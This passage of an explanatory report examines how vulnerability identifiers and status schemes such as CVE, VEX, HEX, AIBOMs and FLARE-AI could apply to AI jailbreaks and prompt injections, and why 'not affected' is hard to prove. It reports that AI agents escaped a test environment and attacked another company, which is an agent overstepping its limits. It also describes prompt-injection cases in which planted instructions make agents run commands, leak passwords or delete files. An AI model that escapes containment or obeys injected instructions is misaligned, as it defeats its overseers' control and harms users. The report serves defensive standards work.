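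CERT/CC, the coordination centre for software vulnerabilities at Carnegie Mellon University, is ready to use CVEs for AI flaws. FLARE-AI, the reporting tool that Longpre and colleagues built, can send reports into CERT/CC's system. Lauren McIlvenny, who directs threat analysis at the institute that runs CERT/CC and advised the FLARE-AI team, says in Carnegie Mellon's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* that "we can issue CVE" identifiers so that all affected vendors, integrators and users learn of a flaw. She is concerned that someone who reports a problem in one model does not check whether other vendors' products share it. She does not specify which flaws would qualify, so her statement is compatible with the working group's emphasis on applications.

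Others doubt that CVE or anything like it can be extended this far. *Position* (2024) argues that applying existing cybersecurity methods to AI is "doomed to fail", partly because reports may expose valuable data or models and partly because it is hard to get the right organisation to take ownership of a vulnerability. Cattell and Ghosh (2024) note that, unlike a flaw in conventional software, a flaw in a machine-learning model has to meet a threshold of statistical validity. One strange answer may therefore not be enough to justify an identifier.

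*Establishing Minimum Elements for Effective Vulnerability Management in AI Software* (Fazelnia, Moshtari and Mirakhorli, 2024) proposes a separate database with its own "AI-CVE" numbers and list of weaknesses. A separate scheme could suit models better, but it would start without the scanners and trackers that already read CVEs. *No CVE, No Problem*, by the security company Zafran, argues that the lack of such identifiers for AI-specific problems already delays fixes after discovery.

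Cybersecurity Dive reported in August 2026 that the CVE programme had given OpenAI and Anthropic temporary authority to assign CVEs to vulnerabilities that their models discover in certain software. This authority has little to do with flaws in the models themselves.

### EchoLeak and other prompt injections with a CVE

The EchoLeak attack has a CVE identifier, CVE-2025-32711. Microsoft assigned it to Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant that can read a company's emails and documents, and not to the underlying language model. The attack depended on several protections failing in turn, including a filter for injected instructions and the controls on which outside addresses could receive data from Copilot's answers. Microsoft fixed the service on its own servers before the flaw became public in June 2025, so customers had nothing to install.

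"Fixed" is a reasonable status for EchoLeak because the name refers to one route by which data could leave one product. The status does not mean that Copilot ignores every malicious email. Microsoft's public description, "AI command injection in M365 Copilot", is so brief that a customer could easily think the fix covers more than that one route.

More such records have followed. In mid-October 2026, GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* listed 19 CVEs under CWE-1427. Four records from 2026 show how suppliers and researchers describe them:

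| CVE | Product and affected versions | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-96893 | GitLab, 19.1 up to the patched releases in each series | A logged-in user could get an AI agent to run commands attributed to someone else |
| CVE-2026-78379 | Amazon Strands Agents Tools, before 0.8.5 | An attacker could run code without the human approval that the tool normally requires |
| CVE-2026-77931 | MoviePilot, up to 3.1.5 | Instructions hidden in web content could lead to commands on the user's machine |
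| CVE-2026-75130 | Context7, up to 2.1.2 | Poisoned instructions could make a connected coding agent leak passwords or delete files |

All four name an ordinary software product with version numbers, and none names a model. The fixes for the first two are ordinary software updates. GitLab tells customers to install 19.2.8, 19.3.5 or 19.4.2, and Amazon tells its customers to upgrade to 0.8.5. A company that includes Amazon's tools in its own product could already publish a normal VEX statement for CVE-2026-78379, with a justification that an engineer can check in the code.

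The records contain a simple form of status. GitLab's entry marks the listed versions as "affected" and all others as "unaffected" by default, while MoviePilot's sets the default to "affected". Giving unlisted versions a default status is riskier than the approach in VEX, which leaves an unlisted product without a status. But these entries show that the CVE format can handle a prompt injection when the flaw belongs to a versioned product.

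These cases support the working group's view that many AI problems belong to applications, but they don't settle how to handle a jailbreak that works on the same model in hundreds of applications. Giving each application a separate CVE would hide the common cause, and a deployer searching for the technique might find only other companies' products. A CVE for the shared model would work more like one for Log4j, which let every supplier that used the library look up the same problem under a single identifier and publish its own status.

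AI attacks remain a tiny part of the CVE list. Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, used a group of AI agents to classify about 128,000 records from 2021 to 2025. The agents judged about 1.57% relevant to AI and put about 0.52% in the narrower category of adversarial attacks. These figures depend on the agents' judgement and on which flaws people submitted, so they do not measure how common such attacks are.

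### Which attacks suppliers will accept reports about

Whether an attack gets a name also depends on whether the supplier accepts reports of it. Piao and colleagues studied the policies of 264 companies that build products with substantial AI capabilities, chosen from the research firm Gartner's market lists. They searched company websites, bug-bounty platforms and the standard files where websites list security contacts. Ninety-six companies, or 36%, had no channel for reporting vulnerabilities. Of the other 168, only 48 had a policy that mentioned AI vulnerabilities.

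The researchers then examined which kinds of flaw those policies declare in scope:

| Kind of flaw | In scope |
|---|---|
| Defined by a traditional security goal, such as protecting data from unauthorised access | 91% |
| Model extraction (copying the model itself) | 90% |
| Adversarial examples (inputs altered to make a model err) | 80% |
| Prompt injection | 71% |
| Harmful output | 45% |
| Jailbreaking | 27% |
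| Hallucination | 17% |

These percentages come from the small group of companies whose policies discuss AI, so they probably overstate coverage across the industry. They also describe only written policy, and a company may investigate a serious jailbreak that its policy excludes. Even so, jailbreaks are much less likely than prompt injections to receive an official name. The high figure for model extraction concerns theft of the model, not of the information inside it, so it doesn't show that policies cover data extraction.

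Piao and colleagues also compared the policies with 320 incidents involving 47 of the companies, drawn from a public database. Most of the incidents concerned content safety, while the policies focused on technical vulnerabilities. A status scheme that relied on suppliers' reporting channels for its list of names would have the same gap.

### Why a model's name is not enough

Suppose a jailbreak now has an agreed name, and the developer of the insurer's model has tested the model against it. The developer announces that the model is "not affected". The insurer's head of security still has to work out whether the system the developer tested is the same as her assistant.

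| Part of the deployed system | A change that could alter the status | Who can make it |
|---|---|---|
| Model snapshot (one trained version) | A retrained model replaces the old one under the same name | Developer |
| Numerical precision | A host compresses the model so that it runs more cheaply | Hosting provider, or a deployer that runs its own copy |
| System prompt | New instructions tell the assistant to be more accommodating | Deployer |
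| Filters | Someone turns off a filter that blocked too many genuine claims | Developer, host or deployer |
| Tools and data access | The assistant gains permission to make payments | Deployer |
| Settings | More random sampling produces a wider range of answers | Deployer, where the service allows it |

The compression in the second row, called *quantisation*, stores the model's parameters with fewer digits. This saves memory but can slightly change the probability of each word in an answer. Two copies with the same name may therefore respond differently to the same jailbreak, even with the same system prompt.

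Existing software identifiers are precise enough to handle ordinary versions. One common type, CPE, includes a vendor and a product, and GitLab's record uses one. Another, the package URL, identifies a package's source, as in `pkg:github/jxxghp/MoviePilot`, and can include a version. Package URLs also have a type for Hugging Face models, whose version can be the exact revision of the files. A deployer that downloads such a model can also compute a *hash*, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file.

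Most businesses that use a leading closed model never receive a model file. They send requests to a service and know the model only by the provider's label. The CVE working group raised this problem in August 2024. According to the CVE Board notes, providers may update AI services daily or more often, so it is unclear which version a vulnerability affects. The board suggested borrowing from its work on cloud services, which have a similar problem.

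The CVE Program's newer rules are still mainly suited to downloadable software. Its *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* requires AI companies that report flaws to identify the product by its repository or download and to give the most usable information they can about affected versions. This works for the software in which their models find bugs, but it would not work for the insurer's assistant, which has no public repository or released versions.

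An *AIBOM* (AI bill of materials) is a machine-readable list of the models, data, software and tools that make up an AI system. It extends the SBOM that the insurer's scanner used for ClaimStore. CycloneDX already lets an SBOM include a machine-learning model as a component. Fazelnia and colleagues propose an AIBOM with fields for the model's name, type, version, creator and architecture, as well as its dependencies and the origin of its data.

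Their worked example shows that such a record can look complete without identifying a system. It describes an attack that reveals whether a particular person's record was in a model's training data. The entry gives the model's name as "Google Prediction API & Amazon ML", which are services from two companies, and its version as "2017". It lists Meta as the creator and all of "Google Cloud and Amazon Web Services" as affected. The example is only an illustration, but a customer of either company could not tell from it whether the model they relied on was at risk. The proposed "status" field also doesn't refer to a particular system. It records whether the vulnerability as a whole is, for instance, unresolved or patched, whereas a VEX status applies to one product at a time.

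An AIBOM can also become inaccurate from one day to the next if the provider changes something without changing the label. Chen, Zaharia and Zou, in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. They combined a set of sensitive questions with a well-known jailbreak, and the share that GPT-4 answered fell from 78% to 31%, while GPT-3.5's share fell only from 100% to 96%. These models are obsolete, but the result shows why a record that said only "GPT-4" would have been misleading. This change was an improvement, but a later update could just as well have made the model more vulnerable.

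The same model can also differ between hosts. In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Gao, Liang and Guestrin asked whether companies that offered Meta's Llama models were serving the model that Meta had released. They sent the same prompts to each company's service and to a reference copy, then tested whether the two sets of answers could have come from the same probability distribution. Their measure of the difference, the maximum mean discrepancy, compares how similar answers are within each set and between the sets:

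MMD²(P, Q) = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

Here x and x′ are answers drawn from the service's distribution P, and y and y′ are answers drawn from the reference copy's distribution Q. The function k scores how alike two answers are. If the service runs the same model with the same settings, answers from different sources resemble each other as much as answers from the same source do, and the result is close to zero. A clearly larger value means something has changed. With about ten answers per prompt, the test detected a typical alteration, such as quantisation, roughly 77% of the time.

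The researchers applied it to 31 services in the summer of 2024 and found that 11 gave answers that differed statistically from the reference model's. Those 11 were not necessarily easier to jailbreak, because a host might have changed the wording of harmless answers without changing refusals. But their customers could not assume that a status for Meta's reference model applied to the service they used.

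The test is also of limited use to the insurer because it needs a trusted reference copy, which exists for an open-weight model but not for a closed one. The insurer could save the assistant's answers to a fixed set of questions and compare them with new answers each week. This might show that something had changed, but not whether the model, a filter or the hosting provider's hardware caused the change, or whether it affected the jailbreak.

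If a standard required an identifier that covered every part of the system, the insurer would need a new status after even a punctuation change in the system prompt, and most of its records would soon be out of date. If the identifier covered only the model, the records would last longer but would often be wrong about the assistant. VEX handles part of this problem by letting a component and the product that contains it have different statuses. The developer could publish one for a dated snapshot with a stated set of filters, and the insurer could publish another for "claims assistant, release 4.2", naming the snapshot it uses. This would work only if the developer kept that snapshot and its filters unchanged, or told its customers about any changes.

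## Which parts of an AI standard have been proposed?

Even if the insurer and the model's developer agreed on which technique and which dated snapshot they were discussing, to exchange statuses they would still need agreed words for the status, a way for whoever finds an attack to tell everyone it affects, and a scale for deciding which attacks to deal with first. Since 2024, several groups have each proposed one of these parts.

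Many of the proposals borrow from VEX, which is less established than its formats suggest. *Signal in the Noise* (2026), from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), calls VEX "more like a promise than a practice" because the industry agrees more on what VEX could be than on how to get there.

### HEX, a status for model behaviour

Five employees of the software company Red Hat proposed the Hazards Exposure eXchange (HEX), the closest proposal to a VEX for model behaviour. *Building Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Mollett and colleagues, 2024) divides AI flaws into security vulnerabilities and safety hazards. A vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker can exploit to damage a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability. A hazard is unexpected behaviour outside the model's stated purpose and scope, such as harmful content or biased decisions.

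Vulnerabilities would go through the existing process, in which the flaw gets a CVE and the model's provider publishes a VEX statement. Hazards often don't meet the usual definition of a security vulnerability, so they would have a parallel system, with a Common Flaws and Exposures (CFE) number in place of the CVE and a HEX record in place of the VEX statement.

Data extraction counts as a vulnerability under this scheme, because a model that reveals what its documentation says it should not reveal has lost confidentiality. Prompt injection is usually a security issue too, though Sidhpurwala and colleagues note that it can also lead to hazards such as toxic output. Jailbreaks are harder to classify. A jailbreak that gets a tutoring model to write a forbidden essay would seem to be a hazard. But the paper also treats output as a loss of confidentiality if it could cause widespread damage and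 is not generally available on the internet, so a jailbreak that produced such output would be a vulnerability. The same technique could therefore receive both a CVE and a CFE number, depending on what people used it for, and a customer would have to look up both.

Suppose a teacher discovers that the homework tutor can be tricked into writing essays disguised as speeches in a play. She starts with the *model card*, the maker's description of the model. The proposal would require every card to explain what the model is for, how people should use it and which problems the maker does not intend to solve. One sample entry reads: "This is an LLM with no protections; prompt injections are out of scope." If the tutor's card similarly excluded jailbreaks, the maker would probably close her report as invalid.

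If the card has no such exclusion and the maker accepts the finding, the maker can ask a neutral committee for a CFE number. If the maker rejects the finding, the teacher can take the dispute to an independent panel. Once the maker or the panel accepts the finding, the hazard goes into a public database, and the maker publishes an advisory that points to the entry.

The panel would have to consider statistics, because the teacher might submit 20 essays that the tutor wrote and leave out 2,000 refusals. The maker could argue that an unbiased sample would show no violation of the model card, and the panel could ask for the maker's data to support this. The panel and the maker would then decide whether that data was too sensitive for the teacher to see. This procedure makes sense for a complaint about bias, which concerns how the model usually behaves, but less so for a jailbreak, because an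 attacker can also discard 2,000 refusals and keep the essays.

A HEX record would have the same four statuses as VEX, with "unaffected" in place of "not affected". It would show where the hazard came from by giving an identifier, such as a commit (a fixed point in the revision history of a set of files), and a category, such as the stage of the model's development. The status would depend on how the customer uses the model, since a hazard might affect only some uses. A commit suits the downloadable models that the paper is mainly about, but the insurer rents a closed model and would not know what to put in that field.

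Sidhpurwala and colleagues suggest three justifications for HEX but do not define them, so this table gives the most natural reading of each name.

| Suggested code | Likely meaning | Nearest VEX justification | Problem when someone is attacking the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| `model_use_not_approved` | The hazard arises only in a use that the maker does not approve | None | Attackers do not keep to approved uses |
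| `guardrails_in_place` | Filters or other controls around the model deal with the hazard | `inline_mitigations_already_exist` | The name does not require the controls to stop every known form of the attack |
| `tuned_out` | Further training removed the behaviour | `vulnerable_code_not_present` | Nobody can inspect the model to confirm that the behaviour has gone |

The code `model_use_not_approved` would be reasonable for an accident: if a bank used a model that rates the mood of a text to decide who gets a loan, the maker could fairly reply that it never approved that use. But every jailbreak is a use the maker did not approve, so a supplier could give this justification for all of them. The Waterloo experiment gives reason for caution about `tuned_out`, since retraining a model on thousands of working prompt injections did not protect it from new ones.

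The HEX outline does not include the testing behind a status, although the proposed model card would list the evaluations the maker had run. It also has no rule for when a status should expire. Sidhpurwala and colleagues expect views of what counts as a hazard to change over time and differ between societies, so a HEX status might need revising even if the model had not changed.

The paper recommends only "exploration" of what such a format could offer, and says the justifications and other fields need more research. Two years later, neither HEX nor the CFE system appears to have become a working standard.

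### Statuses for the software around the model

A group led by Petar Radanliev at the University of Oxford has built working prototypes that assign statuses automatically. The prototypes start from an AIBOM, an inventory of an AI system's models, data, software and tools. The prototype in *SBOMs into Agentic AIBOMs* looks up the CVEs for each listed component, monitors the program as it runs and gives each CVE one of four statuses.

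| Status | When the prototype assigns it |
|---|---|
| Not Affected | The inventory lists the flawed component, but the program cannot reach the flawed code or does not use it |
| Affected: Mitigated | The program could reach the flawed code, but controls in the surrounding environment block the attack |
| Affected: Requires Review | The prototype saw the program use the flawed code, and a person needs to judge the risk |
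| Under Investigation | The observations are inconclusive or conflict |

VEX has no equivalent of "Affected: Mitigated". When a product has a flaw and a protection against it, a VEX author must choose between "affected" and "not affected". The extra status would let the author record both, which might suit a filter that usually blocks a jailbreak. The prototype has no "fixed" status.

It also only shows its findings to a human reviewer, and the paper leaves automatic blocking for future work. With the module that assigns the statuses switched off, the output became a plain list of CVEs. The paper calls its modules "agents", but they follow set policies and do not learn. The performance tests used a statistical regression, a data-merging task and a simulation of the checks that stop published statistics from identifying individuals, none of which needs a language model.

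*Execution-Bound Advisory Automation for Agentic AI* (Radanliev, Santos and colleagues, 2026) then applied the idea to systems that combine a language model with tools. Its inventory lists the model files, prompt templates, tool connections and searchable document stores, each with its own hash. This would help identify a deployed system, because a changed prompt template would no longer match its recorded hash. A customer of a closed model could hash only the parts the customer controls.

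The framework treats a vulnerability as exploitable only if three conditions hold:

Affected = present AND activated AND feasible

"Present" means the system contains the flawed component, "activated" means the system used it during the observed run, and "feasible" means the environment allows the attack. In the paper's example, an application's tool connector contains a flawed library for making web requests. An ordinary scanner would raise an alert because the library is present. The framework assigns "Not Affected" if the network rules forbid outgoing connections and it observes none, and "Affected" if the application calls its tools and sends requests to the outside.

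The researchers tested this on about 10,000 component entries, of which 62% came from real software and 38% were synthetic. They report up to 42% fewer false alarms than a method that only matches components with CVEs. Their main measure was the F1 score, which combines precision (P, the share of alerts that are correct) with recall (R, the share of real problems that the method finds):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

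The score rose from 0.78 for simple matching to 0.93 for a trained classifier that also used the extended inventory and the observations. About 22% of the items were specific to AI, such as models, prompts and tools. The extra information changed the status of 31% of these, or roughly 7% of all items. Common reasons were that the application never reached a particular prompt or that network rules isolated a tool.

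These scores do not show how often the statuses were right, because the researchers had no independent list of exploitable flaws and took the framework's own rules as the correct answers. The classifier's score therefore measures how well it reproduced those rules. Radanliev and colleagues acknowledge this, and present the results as evidence of feasibility and internal consistency, not of accuracy in real deployments. Twelve experts also reviewed 250 of the advisories and agreed closely with one another. Some of the experts came from Oxford and Cisco, where several of the researchers work.

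More worryingly, when the researchers deleted 5–20% of the inventory entries and 10–30% of the observations, the rules tended towards "Not Affected" where evidence was missing. This is unsafe for a customer, because a gap in the monitoring could silence a genuine alert, although the paper calls it conservative and a "safety floor". The earlier prototype handled this better by assigning "Under Investigation" when its observations were inconclusive. The newer framework has only "Affected", "Not Affected" and "Fixed".

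Observing a normal run of an AI system can also miss what the system does under attack. An assistant might never call a certain tool while staff test it, then call it because of an instruction hidden in a customer's email. A "Not Affected" status based on an enforced network rule would still be correct, but one based only on the tool not being used in testing might not be.

All these statuses concern CVEs in the software around the model. The framework could assess CVE-2026-78379, the flaw in Amazon's agent tools, because it belongs to a versioned package. It would normally never assess a jailbreak that gets the model to write malware, because the jailbreak has no CVE and no flawed component to match. Giving the jailbreak a CVE would not help much. The model is always present and in use, so the status would depend entirely on whether the model complies with the attacker's request, which can't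 be determined from a log of network connections.

### FLARE-AI and the reporting of attacks

A supplier cannot publish a status for an attack it has not heard about. The 12 reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues examined collect very different amounts of information. The table compares five of them with FLARE-AI, the researchers' own tool. MITRE ATLAS is a catalogue of attacks on AI run by a US non-profit.

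| Reporting system | Covers | Required fields | Total fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's security form | OpenAI's systems | 4 | 7 |
| Anthropic's vulnerability form | Anthropic's systems | 5 | 9–20 |
| Google's AI bug-bounty form | Google's systems | 8–9 | 10–12 |
| CERT/CC | Any system | 13 | 23–29 |
| MITRE ATLAS | Any system | 15 | 53 |
| FLARE-AI | Any system | 6 | 17–30 |

Only three of the 12 systems accept anonymous reports. Only CERT/CC and Google ask whether the finder has already made the flaw public, although the people who handle reports told the researchers they need this information to set priorities. Eight of the systems belong to organisations that coordinate with others after receiving a report, but Longpre and colleagues found no machine-readable standard for what they share.

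FLARE-AI starts with three yes-or-no questions for the finder: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If the flaw involves such material, the tool directs the finder to specialised authorities and does not accept the report. The other two answers determine which of four kinds of report the finder fills in: a real-world incident, a security incident, a vulnerability or a hazard.

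The six required fields cover the reporter, the affected system, the type of flaw, a description, its impact and the time. Finders can add steps for reproducing the flaw, supporting statistics and plans for public disclosure. These optional fields matter because a supplier would need to repeat the test before publishing a status.

The tool produces a file in JSON-LD, a format that links each item to a shared definition so that other programs can interpret it. If the report names a model, the tool suggests sending it to the model's developer and any relevant coordinators and databases. The finder can send the report to them or download it. By default, FLARE-AI does not keep a copy on its server, which reduces the risk of creating a central store of unfixed flaws that attackers could steal.

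Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre estimate in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (2026) that reporting a flaw to a dozen organisations by hand could take a day or more. They released FLARE-AI on July 1 as a demonstration that delivered reports only to a few organisations that had agreed to receive them. Users still had to contact all other organisations by other means. SAFE, another reporting proposal, from the Open Secure AI Alliance, reached the draft stage in August.

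FLARE-AI's reports are meant to work with VEX, but the two use different statuses. The paper lists "exploited", "investigating" and "remediated" as the indicators for its VEX output, and its sample report has no status field. The table compares these indicators with the vocabularies of the other proposals.

| VEX | HEX | First AIBOM prototype | Later AIBOM framework | FLARE-AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
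| Not affected | Unaffected | Not Affected | Not Affected | None |
| Affected | Affected | Affected: Mitigated, Affected: Requires Review | Affected | None |
| Fixed | Fixed | None | Fixed | Remediated |
| Under investigation | Under investigation | Under Investigation | None | Investigating |

"Exploited" does not belong in the "affected" row because it means that attackers have already used the flaw, and a system can be affected long before that happens. The lack of a "not affected" value is a bigger problem because that status lets a customer close an alert. The omission is understandable because people file reports about attacks that worked. Only someone who has examined a product after hearing about the attack can say that the product is not affected.

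FLARE-AI could eventually help to collect such statements. It is designed to let recipients send status updates to the finder and the coordinators. It can also produce reports for CERT/CC, which publishes its vulnerability notes in CSAF, a format that can already list products known not to be affected. In principle, a finder could send one report about a prompt injection to CERT/CC, and each supplier's answer could appear in the resulting note. The paper includes prompt injection, but not jailbreaks, among the flaws it converts into CVE-compatible fields, so jailbreaks might have to be reported another way.

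### Why a severity score cannot stand in for a status

There are already several competing scales for severity. Anthropic has a July 2026 draft of its Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, and the Frontier Model Forum has the Jailbreak Rating Framework. 0DIN, Mozilla's bug-bounty programme for AI, has a formula called JEF that produces a single number, 6.95 in its worked example.

Anthropic's and the Forum's scales apply to jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. Neither was designed to rate an AI tutor that writes a pupil's essay or an insurer's assistant that reveals the company's settlement limits.

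An attack has the same severity for every system. The invented Attack 2026-017, for example, was rated "high" and affected release 4.2 of the insurer's claims assistant. If the insurer also has a coding tool that resists the attack, the severity is "high" for both products, but only the assistant needs attention. If the developer then fixes the assistant's model, its status changes to "fixed". The severity would stay "high", because the attack could do as much harm as before to any system on which it works.

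A severity rating contains a little information about status. To measure what an attacker gains from a jailbreak, an assessor must use it successfully on some model, so a high rating implies that at least one model was vulnerable at the time. A customer with a different model, or a later version of the same one, cannot tell from the rating whether the jailbreak would work on it. The insurer's head of security could not tell from JEF's 6.95 either.

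A score of zero is the easiest to misread. A customer might take the zero in Anthropic's Log4Shell example to mean "not affected" and ignore the jailbreak, even though it could later get the model to find a flaw that no scanner detects.

Severity is useful once the insurer knows which of its products are vulnerable and has to decide which to deal with first.

AIVEX, Devashri Datta's proposed extension to the CycloneDX version of VEX, is mainly about deciding which flaws to fix first, despite its name. Datta (2026) argues in *Moving Beyond Severity Scores* that many organisations struggle to turn SBOMs and VEX documents into clear decisions about risk. SecurityWeek illustrates the problem with two software flaws rated on CVSS, the usual severity scale, which runs from 0 to 10. A flaw in an office analytics dashboard scores 9.8, while one that affects the sensors of a delivery robot in a public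 warehouse scores 5.2. A company that followed the scores would fix the dashboard first, although the robot could injure someone.

Datta's solution has two parts. In the first, which she calls the safety relevance interpretation layer (SRIL), a security team records four things about each flaw:

- whether the component has a safety-critical function;
- which stage of the AI system's life the flaw belongs to, such as training or use;
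- what would happen in the real world if someone exploited it;
- whether the setting in which the system runs makes exploitation easier or harder.

The team has to do this by hand. AIVEX then puts the answers into machine-readable fields and produces a recommendation, such as "remediate now", "defer" or "monitor". Two companies with the same status could reasonably receive different recommendations. The robot's owner might have to act immediately, while a company that uses the same component in a locked test room could wait.

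Datta told SecurityWeek that the software company Flexera was about to ship SRIL to its customers and that another company, Anchore, would include it in its next version. Neither company appears to have publicly confirmed this, and the CycloneDX working group does not appear to have confirmed her claim that it is considering AIVEX.

AIVEX also works only if someone has already determined the status, because it adds its fields to a VEX statement about a known vulnerability. A jailbreak without an identifier would have no VEX statement to extend.

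## What can "affected", "not affected" and "fixed" mean for an AI model?

An engineer can determine the status of ordinary software by reading the code, as ClaimStore's engineer did. Determining a model's status requires attacking the system and looking at the results, which can establish "affected" much more easily than "not affected" or "fixed".

### One success against a thousand refusals

Suppose the homework tutor's supplier wants to publish a status for the technique of presenting forbidden work as fiction. Let T be the set of all messages that count as this technique. The tutor chooses its words partly at random, so let r stand for the random choices behind one answer. V(x, r) is true if the tutor, given message x and random choices r, writes the essay. The two main statuses are then:

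Affected: ∃x ∈ T, ∃r: V(x, r)

Not affected: ∀x ∈ T, ∀r: ¬V(x, r)

The first line means that at least one message in T works at least once, and the second means that no message in T ever works. A single essay is enough to prove the first, but a thousand refusals do not prove the second, because another wording, or the same wording on another try, might work.

Logicians call these two forms Σ₁ and Π₁ statements. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (Kang and Kim, 2026) applies the distinction to computer security. An exploit is finite evidence that anyone can check, but no such evidence exists for the absence of exploits. The paper cites Edsger Dijkstra's 1970 point that testing can show that a program has bugs, but never that it has none.

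A better attacker does not remove the problem. Kang and Kim consider a search in which one program proposes attacks, a checker tests each one, and a rule determines when to stop. Any attack the search reports is real, but however good the proposals are, it gives up on infinitely many unsafe programs without finding an attack. A run of failures looks the same whether no attack exists or the right one has not come up yet. The theorem concerns methods meant to work for every program, so the tutor's supplier cannot use it to determine whether its own failed search missed an attack.

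OpenAI had a failure of this kind in July 2026, when its agents escaped an isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face. According to Kang and Kim, OpenAI had tested and validated the environment, but the agents combined several vulnerabilities that no test had covered.

A supplier can sometimes prove "not affected" without trying every input. The usual method is to find a property that is true when the program starts, stays true after every step and rules out the bad outcome. The ClaimStore engineer used a simple version of this. No part of ClaimStore calls the TIFF reader, so no image can reach it, and she did not need to try any. The tutor's refusals, however, come from training, and nobody can tell from its parameters which messages will get past them.

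"Under investigation" raises a different problem, because an investigation of a model may have no natural end. ClaimStore's engineer could finish because she had a limited amount of code to trace. People attacking the tutor stop when they succeed or when they run out of time and money. If they run out before they succeed, VEX has no status for what they have learned.

### Three meanings of "fixed"

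An ordinary program that contains the corrected code is free of the flaw, but a model can still be vulnerable after it has been changed. The tutor's supplier can easily show that it retrained the model or added a filter, yet that does not mean the attack has stopped working.

| What no longer works | How the supplier could check | What a pupil might still do |
|---|---|---|
| The reported message | Send it again many times | Change a few words |
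| The technique | Try new versions until the budget runs out | Find a version that the testers missed |
| The whole weakness | No amount of testing would be enough | Use a different technique |

The set T gets larger with each row. In all three rows, "fixed" is a claim about every message in T, so it is as hard to establish as "not affected". Some doubt remains even in the first row, because repeated refusals of one message make a later success less likely but don't rule it out.

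Adding more messages to a blocklist will not turn the first kind of fix into the third. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that no finite blocklist can stop every program with a given kind of dangerous behaviour, because infinitely many programs share it. The proof is about programs that an AI agent runs, but a blocklist of messages has a similar limit, because a pupil can always word a request another way.

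### Vassilev's proof

Some researchers have tried to prove that no AI system could ever deserve the status "not affected by jailbreaks". The best-known attempt is Apostol Vassilev's *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2026), published in *IEEE Security & Privacy*. Vassilev, a senior scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), told its press office that "there is no finite set of guardrails that is universally robust against adversarial prompts".

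In the preprint, Vassilev (2025) starts from three premises:

- Everything an AI system does is computation, so a guardrail can be treated as a *checker*, a program that accepts a statement only when it receives a valid proof of it.
- The guardrails form a finite set of rules.
- Prompts can be of any length, so there are infinitely many forbidden ones. Anyone can make a forbidden prompt longer by adding a harmless sentence.

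He then adapts a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem that the mathematician Gregory Chaitin published in 1974. The proof has five steps:

1. Choose a large number n, and consider the statement "every program that outputs prompt x is more than n bits long".
2. Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. The statement is therefore true of infinitely many forbidden prompts.
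3. Suppose the checker could verify the statement for one of them. Somebody could then write a program that goes through the forbidden prompts and all possible proofs, and outputs the first prompt for which the checker accepts a proof.
4. This program needs about log₂ n bits to store the number n, plus a fixed number of bits for everything else. If n is large enough, the whole program is shorter than n bits.
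5. The program would then output a prompt that no program of its length can output. This is a contradiction, so the checker can never verify the statement for any forbidden prompt.

In symbols, for every checker C there is a true statement T such that C(T, p) ≠ 1 for every proof p. (In the earlier formulas, T was the set of messages.) Vassilev concludes that for any policy, some adversarial prompts will evade it.

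This conclusion does not follow from the proof. The checker cannot verify a statement about the length of the programs that output a prompt, but a filter can block the prompt without that information. The preprint defines the forbidden prompts as those that the policy "deems unacceptable and blocks", so the guardrails already stop the prompts in the proof. Vassilev would need a further argument to show that a prompt gets through because the checker cannot prove something about it, and the preprint does not contain one.

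A tutor that refuses every message is a counterexample, because it needs only one rule and nobody can jailbreak it. Any correct version of the claim must therefore require that the system also answer acceptable requests.

Vassilev's second theorem is about real systems, which limit the length of a prompt. The proof considers two cases, and in one of them the statement about program length is false, so the checker's failure to verify it does not reveal an unprovable truth. Vassilev is more convincing when he observes that there are not enough resources on Earth to test every prompt that fits into a modern model.

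Nobody appears to have published a criticism that names the paper. But Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) address the same question with more careful assumptions in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*. They call a guard *sound* if it blocks every forbidden output, *permissive* if it passes every permitted one, and *exact* if it does both. They prove that, for a model that could produce any text, an exact guard exists if and only if an algorithm can decide whether an output breaks the policy.

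Such an algorithm exists for a list of banned phrases, but not for a policy that forbids exactly those programs that would do something harmful when run. Any guard that blocks every harmful program must also block infinitely many harmless ones.

Amer and colleagues also explain what their theorem leaves open. If a model's outputs have a maximum length, an exact guard exists in principle, though there may be no practical way to build it. A guard can also make infinitely many mistakes and still be right almost all the time in ordinary use. Some rules are easier to enforce on actions than on text, because a monitor that sees every action a system takes and can stop each one can enforce a ban on specified actions exactly. The insurer may never know whether some message could persuade its assistant to approve a payment, but it can make the payment system reject every payment the assistant requests.

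*The Defense Trilemma* (2026) considers defences that rewrite a prompt before the model reads it. If the rewritten prompt changes only gradually as the original changes, and safe prompts are left alone, then the defence must also leave unaltered at least one prompt on the boundary between safe and unsafe. Under further conditions, a region of unsafe prompts remains unsafe after rewriting. The result does not cover a filter that rejects prompts outright, because such a filter does not meet the assumption of gradual change.

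None of these results shows how hard it is to find a prompt that works. Vassilev acknowledges that his proof provides no method for finding one. According to NIST, he advises constantly searching for new attacks, updating the guardrails and preparing to recover quickly, to make new exploits cost more than attackers can afford. A deployer deciding whether to keep a system running needs to know about that cost, and FAR.AI's dollar figures for jailbreaking leading models are more useful for this than any of the theorems.

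### What happens when the attacker adapts

The experimental evidence against a simple "not affected" is stronger than Vassilev's proof. In an *adaptive attack*, the attacker adjusts to the defence instead of working through a fixed list of known attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) used adaptive attacks on 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

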